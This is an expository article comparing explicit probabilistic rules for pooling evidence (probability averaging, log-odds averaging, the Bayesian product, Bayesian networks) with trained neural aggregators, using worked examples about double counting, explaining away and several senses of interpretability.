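# Interpreting Learned Networks and Explicit Probabilistic Rules for Combining Evidence

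## What are the two ways of combining evidence?

Combining evidence means turning several pieces of evidence about one unknown answer into a single answer, usually a probability. Statisticians and philosophers often call it aggregation or pooling. In an example from Eric Neyman's thesis *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a meteorologist consults three weather models about a hurricane near Miami, gets 10%, 25% and 70% for a direct hit, and must give the governor of Florida one number. Hospital software may have to turn thousands of small patches from one tissue image into one diagnosis. A team that needs labelled training data may collect conflicting votes from crowd workers and keyword rules. Here, a source is anything that supplies one piece of evidence, such as a weather model, an image patch, a crowd worker or a written report.

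The two main ways to combine evidence are an explicit rule and a learned aggregator. An explicit rule is a formula that someone writes in advance in terms of probabilities. Its numbers may come from expert judgement or from data. A learned aggregator is a neural network trained on past cases to map the evidence from all the sources to one answer. The choice between them affects accuracy and how well a person can follow the step from evidence to answer.

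### Odds, likelihood ratios and factors

Suppose a source reports on a claim that is either true or false. The likelihood ratio of the report is the probability of getting that report if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. A ratio of 4 means the report is four times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. A ratio of 1 means the report is not evidence either way, and a ratio below 1 means it is evidence against the claim.

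Likelihood ratios work most easily with odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability of its negation, so a probability of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 4:1. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then takes one multiplication:

> odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. The log-odds of a claim with probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)), which is zero when p is 0.5, positive above that and negative below. Each report adds its weight of evidence, the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, to the log-odds.

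When there are more than two possible answers, one likelihood ratio is not enough to describe a piece of evidence. A factor is a function that assigns each possible answer a number for how strongly the evidence favours it. Only the relative sizes of these numbers matter, so a factor with the values 0.8 for "true" and 0.2 for "false" is equivalent to a likelihood ratio of 4.

Multiplying the factors of several sources assumes that the sources are conditionally independent, meaning that once the true answer is known, one source's report doesn't help predict another's. Two laboratories that run different tests on separate samples may come close to this. Two newspapers that print the same agency story do not, because a reader who knows whether the story is true can still predict the second paper's version from the first.

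### Three explicit rules

The simplest rule averages probabilities. If source i on its own would justify the probability pᵢ, and there are n sources, the combined probability is

> p = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

This is linear pooling. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) traces it to a 1961 paper by Stone and perhaps to Laplace. A weighted version gives better sources a larger share, with the shares adding to 1.

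Another rule averages log-odds:

> ln(p / (1 − p)) = [ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) + … + ln(pₙ / (1 − pₙ))] / n

It is also called logarithmic or geometric pooling. For a yes-or-no question, it gives the same result as taking the geometric mean of the "yes" probabilities and that of the "no" probabilities, then rescaling the two means so that they add to 1. Douven (2026) writes out this identity in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*.

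The Bayesian product starts from the prior odds, meaning the odds before any source has reported, and multiplies in every likelihood ratio:

> odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

Suppose a hypothesis has prior odds of 1:1, and sources A, B and C give reports with likelihood ratios of 4, 3 and 1/2. Alone, A's report would justify a probability of 0.8, B's would justify 0.75, and C's, which is evidence against the hypothesis, would justify 0.333. Multiplying the likelihood ratios gives odds of 6:1, or a probability of 0.857. Averaging the three log-odds (1.386, 1.099 and −0.693) gives 0.597, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.645. Averaging the three probabilities gives about 0.628.

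The prior should be counted only once. Suppose that only one claim in ten of this kind is true, so the prior odds are 1:9. The product is then 6:9, a probability of 0.4. But each source's own conclusion already includes the low base rate: A's is 4:9, B's is 3:9 and C's is 1:18. Multiplying these conclusions together counts the base rate three times and gives odds of about 1:120. This mistake is easy to miss because it doesn't change the result when the prior odds are even.

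The rules also treat a near-certain "no" differently. In an example from *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, a monster hides under one of three beds. One expert checks the first bed, finds nothing, and gives it a 0.04% probability, splitting the rest evenly between the other two. Another expert does the same with the second bed. The obvious conclusion is that the monster is under the third bed, but the average of probabilities gives that bed only 49.98%. The average of log-odds gives it about 94.6%, and the product, from an even prior, about 99.8%.

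With three or more possible answers, though, the average of log-odds depends on how finely the answers divide the possibilities. In *Opinion Pooling*, Elkin and Pettigrew (2025) describe two forecasters who both give "no rain" a probability of 0.5 but disagree about whether any rain would be heavy or light. If the possible answers are "rain" and "no rain", the combined probability of "no rain" is 0.5. If they are "heavy", "light" and "none", it is slightly above 0.51, although neither forecaster has changed their opinion about whether it will rain.

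### Why agreement compounds under a product

The product gives 0.857, which is higher than the probability that A, B or C would justify alone, even though C disagrees. Neither average can do this on a yes-or-no question, because a mean always lies between its smallest and largest inputs. For example, two sources at 0.8 average to 0.8 under both averaging rules, but with even prior odds their product gives odds of 16:1, or a probability of 0.94.

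Which behaviour is right depends on whether the sources have separate evidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* uses the example of a coin of unknown bias, where every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Two experts forecast whether tomorrow's flip will land heads. An expert who has seen one flip land heads should answer 2/3. If both experts saw the same flip, the right combined forecast is still 2/3, which both averages give. If they saw two different flips, both heads, the right forecast is 3/4, but both averages still give 2/3.

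The product is also inexact for the two different flips. Each expert's report has a likelihood ratio of 2, so the product gives odds of 4:1, or a probability of 0.8. The flips are independent given the coin's bias, but not given tomorrow's result, which is the claim in question. Evidence from separate observations can therefore overlap enough to make the product too high.

Dietrich and List distinguish the two ways by who learns new information. In the running example, suppose a new fact has a likelihood ratio of 2. If only A learns it before the pooling, the product is 12:1, the same as if the group learns it after the pooling. The average of log-odds gives a probability of 0.696 in the first case and 0.784 in the second. If all three sources learn the fact before the pooling, the average of log-odds gives 0.784, the same as if the group had learned it afterwards, but the product counts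 the fact three times and reaches 48:1. Dietrich and List prove that multiplicative rules are the only ones for which the order never matters when a single source learns something privately. With averages of log-odds, the order never matters when all the sources learn the same information.

Some philosophers have treated compounding as a defect because they think a group's probability should stay within the range of its members' probabilities. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) call the effect synergy and argue that a good rule should have it. In the standard example, which Elkin and Pettigrew retell, a doctor who is 97% confident in a drug dosage learns that an equally qualified colleague is 96% confident in it. Intuitively, the first doctor should become more confident, but any average of the two probabilities would make that doctor less confident. Multiplying the doctors' odds,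 starting from even prior odds, gives 776:1. That looks too high for two people who presumably work from the same chart and have the same training, so the example supports some compounding, but not the full amount. *Updating on the evidence of others* (Pettigrew and Weisberg, 2024) discusses Dietrich's related result that, for opinions about objective chances, a multiplicative rule in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own, even when that person reports only an opinion.

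Averaging probabilities is also close to ideal in one setting. In *Aggregating Learned Probabilistic Beliefs*, Maynard-Reid and Chajewska (2001) consider experts who each estimate a distribution from part of a common stream of data. They define the best combined estimate as the one a person would learn from all the data together. If one expert saw 60 successes in 100 trials and another saw 240 in a different 300, the combined record is 300 in 400, or 0.75, which is the average of 0.6 and 0.8 weighted by number of trials. These experts are estimating a rate, whereas A, B and C are offering clues about one fact, and averaging clues loses the extra strength that comes from agreement.

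Copied reports are the product's main weakness. Suppose a fourth source repeats A's report word for word and nobody notices. The copy adds no information, so the right answer stays at 0.857 if A, B and C are conditionally independent.

| Rule | A, B and C | A's report copied once | A's report copied ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of probabilities | 0.628 | 0.671 | 0.760 |
| Average of log-odds | 0.645 | 0.689 | 0.769 |
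| Bayesian product | 0.857 | 0.960 | above 0.9999 |

The averages also rise with each copy of A, because A gets more weight. But they can never exceed A's own 0.8, whereas the product approaches certainty as more copies are added.

Most real sources fall between exact copies and independent witnesses, and a weighted rule can handle these cases. It multiplies each source's weight of evidence by a number w and adds the results to the prior log-odds. Setting w to 1 gives the product, and setting it to 1/n, where n is the number of sources, gives the average of log-odds. Forecasters call moving from the average towards the product extremizing. According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, Satopää and colleagues got good results on real forecasts with w at 2/n. For A, B and C, that gives odds of about 3.3:1, or 0.768. Douven cites earlier work that recommends the plain average of log-odds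 when sources are conditionally independent and well calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities match how often they turn out right. Under those assumptions, however, Bayes' rule adds the full weights of evidence, so the average is too cautious.

### Factor graphs and sum-product networks

Multiplying a prior by one factor per source is a simple case of a factor graph, which is a diagram of a function that splits into a product of smaller functions, called factors. *Representing Higher-Order Networks* (2026) defines the graph as having a node for each variable and each factor, with a line joining a factor to a variable exactly when the factor depends on that variable. The running example has one variable for the answer and one for each report. The prior is a factor attached to the answer alone, and three more factors each join the answer to one report. If C sometimes copies A, the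 modeller can add a factor that joins their two reports and removes the double counting, provided it has the right numbers in it.

*A Survey on Programmatic Weak Supervision* (Zhang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022) describes factor graphs of this kind for noisy labels. The sources are short programs, crowd workers or existing models, and each votes on an item or abstains. The true labels are unknown, so a method called data programming chooses the numbers in the factors that make the observed votes most probable, summing over every label the items could have. Users can declare that two sources are similar, that one reinforces or corrects the other, or that they exclude each other. Later methods estimate these links from the votes, while some models in this field assume conditional independence.

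Answering a query with a large factor graph can take time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. A sum-product network is built to avoid this. París, Sánchez-Cauce and Díez (*Sum-product networks*, 2020) describe it as a graph without cycles whose end nodes hold simple distributions over single variables and whose inner nodes take weighted sums or products. Poon and Domingos (*Sum-Product Networks*, 2012) proved that one pass through such a graph gives the correct probability of any evidence if all the branches under a sum cover the same variables and no variable appears as true in one branch of a product and as false in another. The pass takes time proportional to the graph's size.

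The running example fits into a very small one. Suppose A's report has probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false, B's has 0.6 and 0.2, and C's has 0.3 and 0.6. Multiplying these gives 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.144 for the "true" branch and 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.024 for the "false" branch. The top node weights each product by its prior of 0.5 and adds the results to get 0.084. The "true" branch contributes 0.072 of that total, a share of 0.857, which matches the earlier result.

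### The forms of learned aggregator

A learned aggregator is a network trained on past cases with known answers. The network takes in the evidence from all the sources, and a training procedure adjusts its parameters until its outputs match the answers as closely as possible. Nobody has to write down a likelihood ratio, a prior or an independence assumption. If some sources often copy others, training can compensate for the copying, provided that it also occurs in the past cases.

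When every source already supplies a number, a small network over those scores will do. Douven asked 15 language models for probabilities on yes-or-no questions from Manifold Markets, a play-money prediction site, and trained a network to combine them. The 15 probabilities enter a layer of 64 units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and replaces a negative result with zero. A further 32 units do the same to those 64 values, and a final unit turns the result into a probability. The design has 3,137 adjustable numbers, and for the main test Douven trained it on 160 resolved questions. Douven also fitted a logistic regression, which has one weight per source:

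> log-odds = b + w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₅p₁₅

It learns from the same data using only 16 numbers. It falls between the two approaches because its weights come from training but its form is as simple as an explicit rule's.

An image patch does not arrive as a single score. Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, deal with this by attention pooling. One network turns each patch k into a vector hₖ, a short list of numbers. A second small network computes a relevance score sₖ from that vector, and a standard formula converts the scores into positive weights that add to 1:

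> aₖ = exp(sₖ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

> z = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + aₙhₙ

An output layer then turns the combined vector z into a probability for the whole image. Ilse and colleagues propose that doctors use the weights to find the patches that led to a diagnosis, but a large weight does not show whether the patch raised or lowered that probability.

The same paper relies on a theorem that every scoring function that ignores the order of its inputs has the form g(f(x₁) + … + f(xₙ)) for some functions f and g. In the Bayesian product, f is the weight of evidence, and g adds the prior log-odds and converts the total to a probability. In a learned aggregator, training determines f and g, and f usually produces a vector instead of the explicit rule's single number. Attention pooling is closer to the averages, since its weights add to 1, so ten identical patches produce exactly the same z as one.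 That may be harmless for patches of a single tissue sample, but with this kind of pooling, ten independent witnesses giving the same account would produce the same result as one.

Attention pooling also encodes each source separately before combining them. A graph network instead represents each source as a node and links related sources, such as two reports from one news agency. In every round, each node updates its vector with information from its neighbours, so by the time a final layer computes the answer, one source's vector may already contain a good deal of information about another. In a transformer, the design behind today's large language models, every source can influence every other at each layer, and the network recomputes the strength of each influence for each input. A language model that reads a dozen reports as text and then states a probability combines evidence in this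 way, with no single layer dedicated to combining it.

### What "interpretable" can mean

The word "interpretable" covers at least four separate properties, and a rule can have some of them without the others.

One is that a person can recompute the answer. For A, B and C, that means multiplying three small numbers. Douven's network is also a fixed formula, with 3,137 numbers, so a person with enough time could work through a case by hand, but would probably understand little more afterward. A large transformer has billions of parameters, which is too many to work through by hand.

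A person may instead want to split the answer into contributions from each source. The product allows this in log-odds, where A contributes 1.39, B 1.10 and C −0.69, for a total of 1.79. The average of probabilities allows it directly, with contributions of 0.267 from A, 0.250 from B and 0.111 from C, for a total of 0.628. In a network with hidden layers, the effect of A's report can depend on what B and C reported, and in that case no single number is A's contribution.

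A stricter requirement is that one assumption can be changed without changing the others. If B proves less reliable than people thought and its likelihood ratio drops from 3 to 1.5, the product falls to 3:1, while the numbers for A and C stay the same. Douven's logistic regression does worse on this requirement, although Douven calls its weights "interpretable by construction" and a person can easily recompute its answers and split them up. Training sets all 15 weights together, so if one of the language models got worse, the best weights for the other 14 would probably change too.

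Finally, the methods differ in how easily a person can tell what each internal quantity stands for. The 4 attached to A is a ratio of two probabilities, and anyone with a record of A's past reports can check it. In Douven's regression, nine of the fifteen weights are negative, so a higher probability from one of those nine models lowers the combined answer. Such a weight makes sense only alongside the other weights and doesn't measure the model's reliability. The 64 values in the first layer of Douven's network have no assigned meaning, so a person has to run experiments after training to find out what they represent.

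## What can a reader check in an explicit rule, and where does that stop?

In log-odds, the Bayesian product is a sum with one line for the prior and one for each source, so a reader can check it line by line. The lines come from applying Bayes' rule to a claim H and to its negation, given a report E:

> P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

> P(not H | E) = P(E | not H) × P(not H) / P(E)

Dividing one equation by the other cancels P(E), the overall probability of getting the report. Taking logarithms then gives

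> log-odds after E = log-odds before E + ln[P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

The last term is the weight of evidence. In *Weight of Evidence*, the statistician I. J. Good calls the topic "almost as important as that of probability itself". Alan Turing used the same quantity in wartime codebreaking and measured it in decibans, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm.

When several reports are conditionally independent, the probability of getting all of them is the product of their separate probabilities, both under H and under its negation. Their weights therefore add:

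| Line | Likelihood ratio | Weight (natural log) | Weight (decibans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior odds of 1:1 | – | 0 | 0 |
| A | 4 | +1.386 | +6.0 |
| B | 3 | +1.099 | +4.8 |
| C | 1/2 | −0.693 | −3.0 |
| Total | 6 | +1.792 | +7.8 |

A reader who distrusts C can cross out its line, which leaves odds of 12:1, or a probability of 0.923. Crossing out A instead leaves a probability of 0.6, and crossing out B leaves 0.667, so the conclusion depends more on A than on B. If only one in a hundred claims of this kind is true, the prior's line becomes −4.595, the other lines stay the same, and the final probability drops to 0.057. Because the three reports together multiply the odds by 6, the reader can also work out that the final probability stays above one half as long as the prior probability is above 1/7.

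The average of log-odds is also a sum, but each source's term depends on the number of sources. A contributes 1.386 / 3 = 0.462 when there are three sources and 1.386 / 2 = 0.693 when C is removed, even though we have learned nothing new about A.

### Finding double counting

The sum is right only if the sources are conditionally independent, and the numbers 4, 3 and 1/2 don't show whether they are. For that, the reader needs a record of past cases. Suppose it looks like this:

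| Past cases | A gave this report | B gave this report | Both, if independent | Both, in the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 true claims | 800 | 540 | 432 | 528 |
| 1,000 false claims | 200 | 180 | 36 | 132 |

As in the running example, A alone has a likelihood ratio of 800/200 = 4 and B alone has one of 540/180 = 3. Multiplying them gives 12, but in the record the two reports together have a likelihood ratio of only 528/132 = 4, the same as A's alone. When A reports, B also reports 66% of the time, whether the claim is true or false. We would expect this if B gets its information from A and sometimes garbles it.

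The general formula is

> weight of A and B together = weight of A + weight of B given A

Here the weight of B given A is zero. Setting B's line to zero lowers the total to 0.693, which reduces the probability from 0.857 to 0.667. The correction changes only one line, but finding the error required a record of cases where both sources had reported and the truth later became known. Ten sources make 45 pairs to check, and checking them all can still miss a dependence, because three sources can be jointly dependent even when every pair looks independent.

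### Proved properties of pooling rules

Often a source supplies only a probability, without the record needed to work out a likelihood ratio. A reader can't check that source's contribution, but can still examine how the rule behaves as a whole. Genest and Zidek (1986) reviewed the early work on this question in *Combining Probability Distributions*. Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues (2022), in *Fusion of Probability Density Functions*, still found no universally accepted rule. When the sources are Bayesian, the ideal answer is the probability that follows from all their data together. Koliander and colleagues point out that calculating it generally takes more than the sources' conclusions, and may also require their priors, their likelihoods and the dependencies between them.

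Dietrich and List compare the rules by four properties:

| Property | Average of probabilities | Average of log-odds | Bayesian product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity: if all sources give the same probabilities, the rule returns them | Yes | Yes | No |
| External Bayesianity: news that every source learns has the same effect before or after pooling | No | Yes | No |
| Individualwise Bayesianity: news that one source learns has the same effect before or after pooling | No | No | Yes |
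| Eventwise independence: the combined probability of an event depends only on the sources' probabilities for that event | Yes | No | No |

Dietrich and List defend unanimity only for sources that share the same information, because agreement based on separate evidence should compound.

In the running example, the average of probabilities fails external Bayesianity. If all three sources learn a fact with a likelihood ratio of 2, their probabilities rise to 0.889, 0.857 and 0.5, which average to 0.749. If the group averages first and then updates on the fact, it gets 0.771. Dietrich and List warn that someone who controls when the fact comes out could use this gap to steer the result.

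Eventwise independence also restricts how sources can be weighted. With more than two possible answers, the only rules that satisfy both it and unanimity are weighted averages of probabilities in which each source keeps the same weight for every event, so a rule can't trust different experts on different questions. Suppose one expert gives three outcomes probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Using only the first expert for the first outcome, only the second for the last, and an equal average for the middle one gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.5, which add up to 1.4 instead of 1.

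Weighted sums of log-odds are easy to test for external Bayesianity. A shared fact with likelihood ratio L adds ln L to every source's log-odds, so it moves the combined answer by ln L times the sum of the weights. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) states that the weights must therefore add to 1. The extremized rule that gives each of n sources a weight of 2/n has weights that add to 2, so it counts a shared fact twice. If only one source learns a fact, the rule gives that fact 2/n of its proper weight, so with more than two sources it has neither of the two Bayesian properties. The extra weight is a guess about how much the sources overlap. The reader can see how large the weight is but can't check the guess without data on the sources.

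Averaging and geometric pooling also differ when a source's probabilities are inconsistent, such as 0.6 for "yes" and 0.5 for "no". *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) notes that averaging probabilities typically passes the inconsistency on to the result. Geometric pooling always returns probabilities that add to 1, because its last step rescales them, so a reader who sees only the output can't tell that a source was inconsistent.

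Pennock and Wellman (1999), in *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, cite a proof by Genest that no rule can combine three attractive properties (unanimity, external Bayesianity and a property equivalent to eventwise independence) unless it copies one fixed source. A reader can use such theorems to rule out a formula for a given purpose, but not to check whether the probabilities it produces are accurate.

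### When one report changes the meaning of another

Sometimes even accurate numbers can't be split into a separate share for each source. Suppose the claim is that it rained overnight, and the prior odds are even. Source A reports that the pavement is wet, and source B reports that the garden sprinkler ran. The pavement gets wet if and only if it rains or the sprinkler runs. The sprinkler runs on one night in four, regardless of the weather.

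| Evidence | Probability if it rained | Probability if it didn't | Likelihood ratio | Probability of rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet pavement | 1 | 1/4 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Sprinkler ran | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.5 |

B's report alone is no evidence about rain. Combined with A's report, it cancels everything that A's report added, because the sprinkler fully accounts for the wet pavement. This pattern is called explaining away. If B had reported that the sprinkler stayed off, rain would be certain.

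Report A alone has a weight of 1.386 and report B alone has a weight of 0, but together they have a weight of 0. Taking A first gives A a contribution of +1.386 and B one of −1.386. Taking B first gives both reports 0. Both calculations apply Bayes' rule correctly and reach the same total, so neither split is the true one. Averaging over the two orders gives +0.693 for A and −0.693 for B, but that is a chosen convention for sharing credit.

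The model is still easy to read. Its formula multiplies the probability of rain, the probability that the sprinkler runs, and the probability of a wet pavement given both. A reader can inspect each factor, and the log of the product is a sum with one term per factor. But the last term depends on both rain and the sprinkler, so the reader cannot divide the total into a separate contribution from each.

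Factors of this kind can also grow quickly. A table for an effect with ten possible yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 rows, one for each combination. *A review of explanation methods for Bayesian networks* (Lacave and Díez, 2002) describes a shortcut called the noisy OR, which treats the causes as acting independently and needs far fewer numbers. The noisy OR still produces explaining away, so using fewer numbers doesn't restore the additive split.

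### Tracing evidence through a larger network

The rain example is a small Bayesian network, a graph with an arrow from each variable to those that depend directly on it. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of its direct predecessors. Multiplying the matching entries from all the tables gives the probability of any complete assignment of values to the variables. Larger networks raise a new difficulty because evidence may affect the answer through a long chain of unobserved variables.

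One way to explain a result is to display the weights on the graph, as *Graphical Explanation in Belief Networks* does (Almond, Madigan and Mosurski, 1997). According to Lacave and Díez, the display uses colour and thickness to show how strongly the evidence bears on each node and link. It also includes an evidence balance sheet, which lists each finding with its weight for or against a hypothesis. These weights depend on the order in which the user enters the findings, as in the example of the wet pavement and the sprinkler.

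INSITE, a program that Suermondt and Cooper (1993) tested in *An Evaluation of Explanations of Probabilistic Inference*, measures a finding's influence by leaving it out and recalculating the answer. It then finds the paths that carry the evidence and marks which support the result and which conflict with it. But if two findings are exact copies and the network correctly represents them as such, removing either one alone changes nothing, so both seem irrelevant. INSITE can also leave out groups of findings, which would reveal the problem, though the number of groups doubles with every finding added. Lacave and Díez describe the program's main shortcoming as the amount of computation, which grows exponentially with the size of the network.

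*Finding, Scoring and Explaining Arguments in Bayesian Networks* (Sevilla, 2021) uses the paths through a network as the explanation. An argument starts from observations and moves through the network's tables to the variable in question. At each step, the method multiplies a table by the evidence that has reached it, sums over the variables it no longer needs, and divides by what the table would give without that evidence. The division separates the effect of the evidence from what the table already contained. An argument's strength is the log-odds it would produce if all possible values of that variable started equally likely.

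Sevilla's main example is ASIA, a small teaching network about lung disease. An abnormal X-ray is evidence for either tuberculosis or lung cancer. If the patient doesn't have tuberculosis, cancer becomes the better explanation. Together, the two observations form an argument for cancer with a strength of ln(0.9515 / 0.0485), or 2.98. Splitting them into separate arguments would lose the interaction, so the method splits an argument only when the product of the parts' effects is close enough to the effect of the whole. For example, bronchitis can cause shortness of breath directly, and it is also evidence of smoking, which can lead to lung cancer and then to shortness of breath. These two routes aren't exactly independent, but treating them separately changes the log-odds by less than 0.03.

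Sevilla tested whether the arguments together reproduce the network's answer by multiplying the prior odds by the effects of all the arguments found, then comparing the result with that of message passing, a standard inference algorithm. The test used 200 random queries on ASIA and 200 on ALARM, a network for monitoring patients under anaesthesia.

| Network | Method | Mean error in probability | Error exceeded in 5% of queries | Median error in log-odds |
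|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASIA | Arguments | 7.8 points | 27.8 points | 0.77 |
| ASIA | Prior only | 17.2 points | 87.0 points | 0.86 |
| ALARM | Arguments | 8.6 points | 37.3 points | 1.63 |
| ALARM | Prior only | 22.4 points | 81.8 points | 1.62 |

On average, the arguments come much closer to the network's probabilities than the prior does. But on ALARM, their median error in log-odds is no better than if the evidence were ignored, and in one query out of twenty the probability is off by more than 37 percentage points. A fluent list of arguments can therefore differ considerably from the calculation it is supposed to explain, even when every number in the network can be inspected. Sevilla suggests that the results on ALARM may be weaker because it required limits on the length of the paths and on how many could be combined. Without limits, 20 paths would allow more than a million combinations.

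### Networks that are hard to compute or merge

ALARM has 37 variables and 509 parameters. Even if every variable had only two values, the network would have about 137 billion possible states. Its structure allows their probabilities to be stored compactly, but answering a question about one variable may still require summing over many combinations of the others. Pennock and Wellman cite Cooper's 1990 result that exact inference in general Bayesian networks is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on every network. That result concerns the worst case; message passing is exact on networks without loops, and INSITE ran ALARM on an Apple Macintosh II. For a dense network, however, a reader may be able to inspect every table but have no practical way to recompute the answer exactly.

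Combining networks from several experts can destroy the structure that made each of them readable. In an example from Pennock and Wellman, two experts agree that two events are independent. One gives each event a probability of 0.5, while the other gives them 0.8 and 0.6. Averaging their joint probabilities gives a 0.365 probability that both events occur. The averaged probabilities of the individual events are 0.65 and 0.55, so independence would require 0.65 × 0.55 = 0.3575. The merged network therefore needs an arrow that neither expert drew. With more variables, the average generally needs arrows between every pair of them.

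Averaging each table separately keeps the arrows, but the result then depends on which way they are drawn, a choice that has nothing to do with the evidence. In Pennock and Wellman's example, two experts' networks each have an arrow from one event to another, and averaging their tables gives a probability of 0.3 that both events happen. Reversing the arrow in both networks raises that probability to 0.333, even though neither expert's beliefs have changed.

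Geometric pooling does better, because it preserves any structure of undirected links that all the experts share. It can still fail on the rain example, where two experts may agree that rain and the sprinkler are independent causes of a wet pavement, but the pooled network will generally need a link between the two causes. Pennock and Wellman prove that, under mild conditions, no pooling rule that satisfies unanimity and doesn't copy a single expert can preserve all such agreed independences.

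When experts disagree about the arrows, putting all their arrows into one graph may produce a cycle, which a Bayesian network can't contain. Reversing an arrow to break the cycle may require new arrows elsewhere. *Some Complexity Considerations in the Combination of Belief Networks* (Matzkevich and Abramson, 1993) proves that finding the fewest reversals, or the fewest new arrows, is NP-hard even for two experts, and concludes that good merged networks will have to come from heuristics. Maynard-Reid and Chajewska later reported good experimental results from an algorithm that learns a merged network using averages of probabilities, so merging can work in practice without a guarantee of finding the simplest result.

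### Whether people understand the explanations

Suermondt and Cooper tested INSITE on six anaesthesia residents and seven medical students. Each participant assessed ten difficult cases, first unaided and then with ALARM's conclusions. INSITE was available to explain those conclusions for half of each participant's cases. This gave 65 assessments with explanations and 65 without.

The clearest difference was that participants added at least one new wrong diagnosis after consulting the computer in seven assessments without explanations and in one with them. An anaesthesiologist judged that they became more confident in 31 assessments with explanations and in 19 without. A simpler measure, based on what participants said they would do next, showed no significant difference in confidence. Participants also rated ALARM's model as too simple in 24 assessments with explanations and in 14 without,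 although the model was the same. The explanations may have helped them notice what it left out, but this result is weak (p = 0.10).

ALARM diagnosed all ten cases correctly, so the experiment can't distinguish better accuracy from greater agreement with the computer. Suermondt and Cooper asked whether explanations would help users reject a wrong conclusion or make them falsely confident in it, but this experiment couldn't test that. The significance tests also treat the 130 assessments as independent evidence, although they came from only 13 people whose habits carried over from case to case. This is another form of double counting, and it probably makes the results look more certain than they are.

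Wording is another source of misunderstanding. Sevilla's program attaches phrases such as "strong inference" to steps according to their log-odds. But Lacave and Díez describe an experiment by Elsaesser and Henrion in which the words people chose for a change in probability matched the difference between the two probabilities more closely than their ratio or the odds ratio. A report with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises a probability of 50% to 80%, but raises 1% only to about 3.9%. Its weight of evidence is 1.386 in both cases, yet many people would probably call only the larger change strong. Sevilla lists a user study as a next step, so it is unclear whether people interpret the program's explanations correctly.

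### Labels and size

In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022), John Wentworth makes the more basic objection that labelling a model's variables does not make it interpretable. In Wentworth's example network, the season affects both rain and a sprinkler, and either can make a pavement wet and slippery. The calculation never uses the words "rain" or "sprinkler", so replacing them with random strings would leave every answer unchanged. The same mathematics could also describe how room temperature and exercise affect someone's sleep. For Wentworth, interpretability means connecting a model's internal quantities to things in the world. A node labelled "tree" therefore needs the same kind of checking as a neuron that seems to respond to trees, and the label may only make people think they have already checked.

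Despite the objection, a reader of the running example can still recompute the total, delete a line, or change the prior if A, B and C are replaced with random strings. A reader can also check the likelihood ratios if someone knows which reports came from which source and which claims turned out true. That knowledge comes from records outside the formula, which is consistent with Wentworth's point.

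Hidden variables are harder to check. Data programming, for example, fits its numbers to noisy votes alone. In a simple version with two equally likely answers, swapping "true" and "false" in the hidden variable, along with the matching probabilities for every source, leaves the probability of the votes unchanged. A source that was right 80% of the time is now right 20% of the time. The votes don't determine which assignment is correct, so the modeller has to assume, for example, that most sources are right more often than not. Even then, if several keyword rules react to the same misleading word, the variable called "true label" may partly track that word.

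A commenter accepts Wentworth's main point but calls the title too strong, because size also matters. The commenter thinks a probabilistic model that solves a problem with 5 unlabelled parameters is obviously easier to interpret than a neural network that needs 5,000, but that neither would be readable in any useful sense if the counts were a trillion and a quadrillion. The commenter expects that probabilistic systems with very broad abilities would also have billions of unlabelled nodes learned from data, and suggests saying only that such systems "can be giant inscrutable messes too".

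This reply fits the evidence from Bayesian networks better than either a blanket claim of transparency or Wentworth's title. A reader can understand three likelihood ratios with or without names. ALARM has 509 parameters and already needs software to explain its answers, and Sevilla's explanations of it are sometimes far off. Another commenter adds that flexible probabilistic models will generally need about as many parameters as neural networks. The exceptions are processes that people understand well enough to constrain tightly, and data so noisy that a simple model captures everything there is to learn. Combining a few noisy forecasts may be an exception, but turning raw pixels from a tissue image into evidence probably isn't.

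## Why is a learned combination rule harder to read?

Size is only part of what makes a learned combination rule harder to read. Training also mixes quantities that a written rule keeps separate, and a network can use the same source differently from case to case. ALARM's 509 parameters are hard to follow all at once, but each is a probability with a stated meaning. Douven's network for combining 15 forecasts has only about six times as many parameters, and none of them individually measures anything definite about a forecaster.

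### What a trained weight mixes together

In the earlier record of past cases, source B gets its information from A and sometimes garbles it. Suppose someone trains a logistic regression on that record, with a = 1 when A gives its report and a = 0 when A stays silent, and with b defined the same way for B. The best fit is

> log-odds = −1.386 + 2.773a + 0b

B's weight is zero because B adds nothing once we know what A did. A source that reported at random would also get a weight of zero. But B's report on its own has a likelihood ratio of 3. If A shuts down, a report from B justifies a probability of 0.75, while one from the random source justifies only 0.5. The fitted formula doesn't distinguish B from the random source. An explicit rule would keep B's reliability and its dependence on A as separate entries.

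The constant is just as easy to misread. It is the weight of A's silence, because A stays silent on 200 of the true claims and 800 of the false ones, but it looks like prior odds of 1:4. Half the claims in the record are true, so the prior log-odds are zero. If only one claim in ten were true, the constant would be −3.584, the weight of A's silence plus the prior log-odds.

Someone who knows the base rate in the training data can correct the prior without changing the network's weights, by adding the change in prior log-odds to the network's output. This works if the output is well calibrated and the sources still respond to true and false claims as they did before. A change in reliability has no similarly easy correction. If B starts doing its own research, refitting the weights requires new cases in which both sources could have reported.

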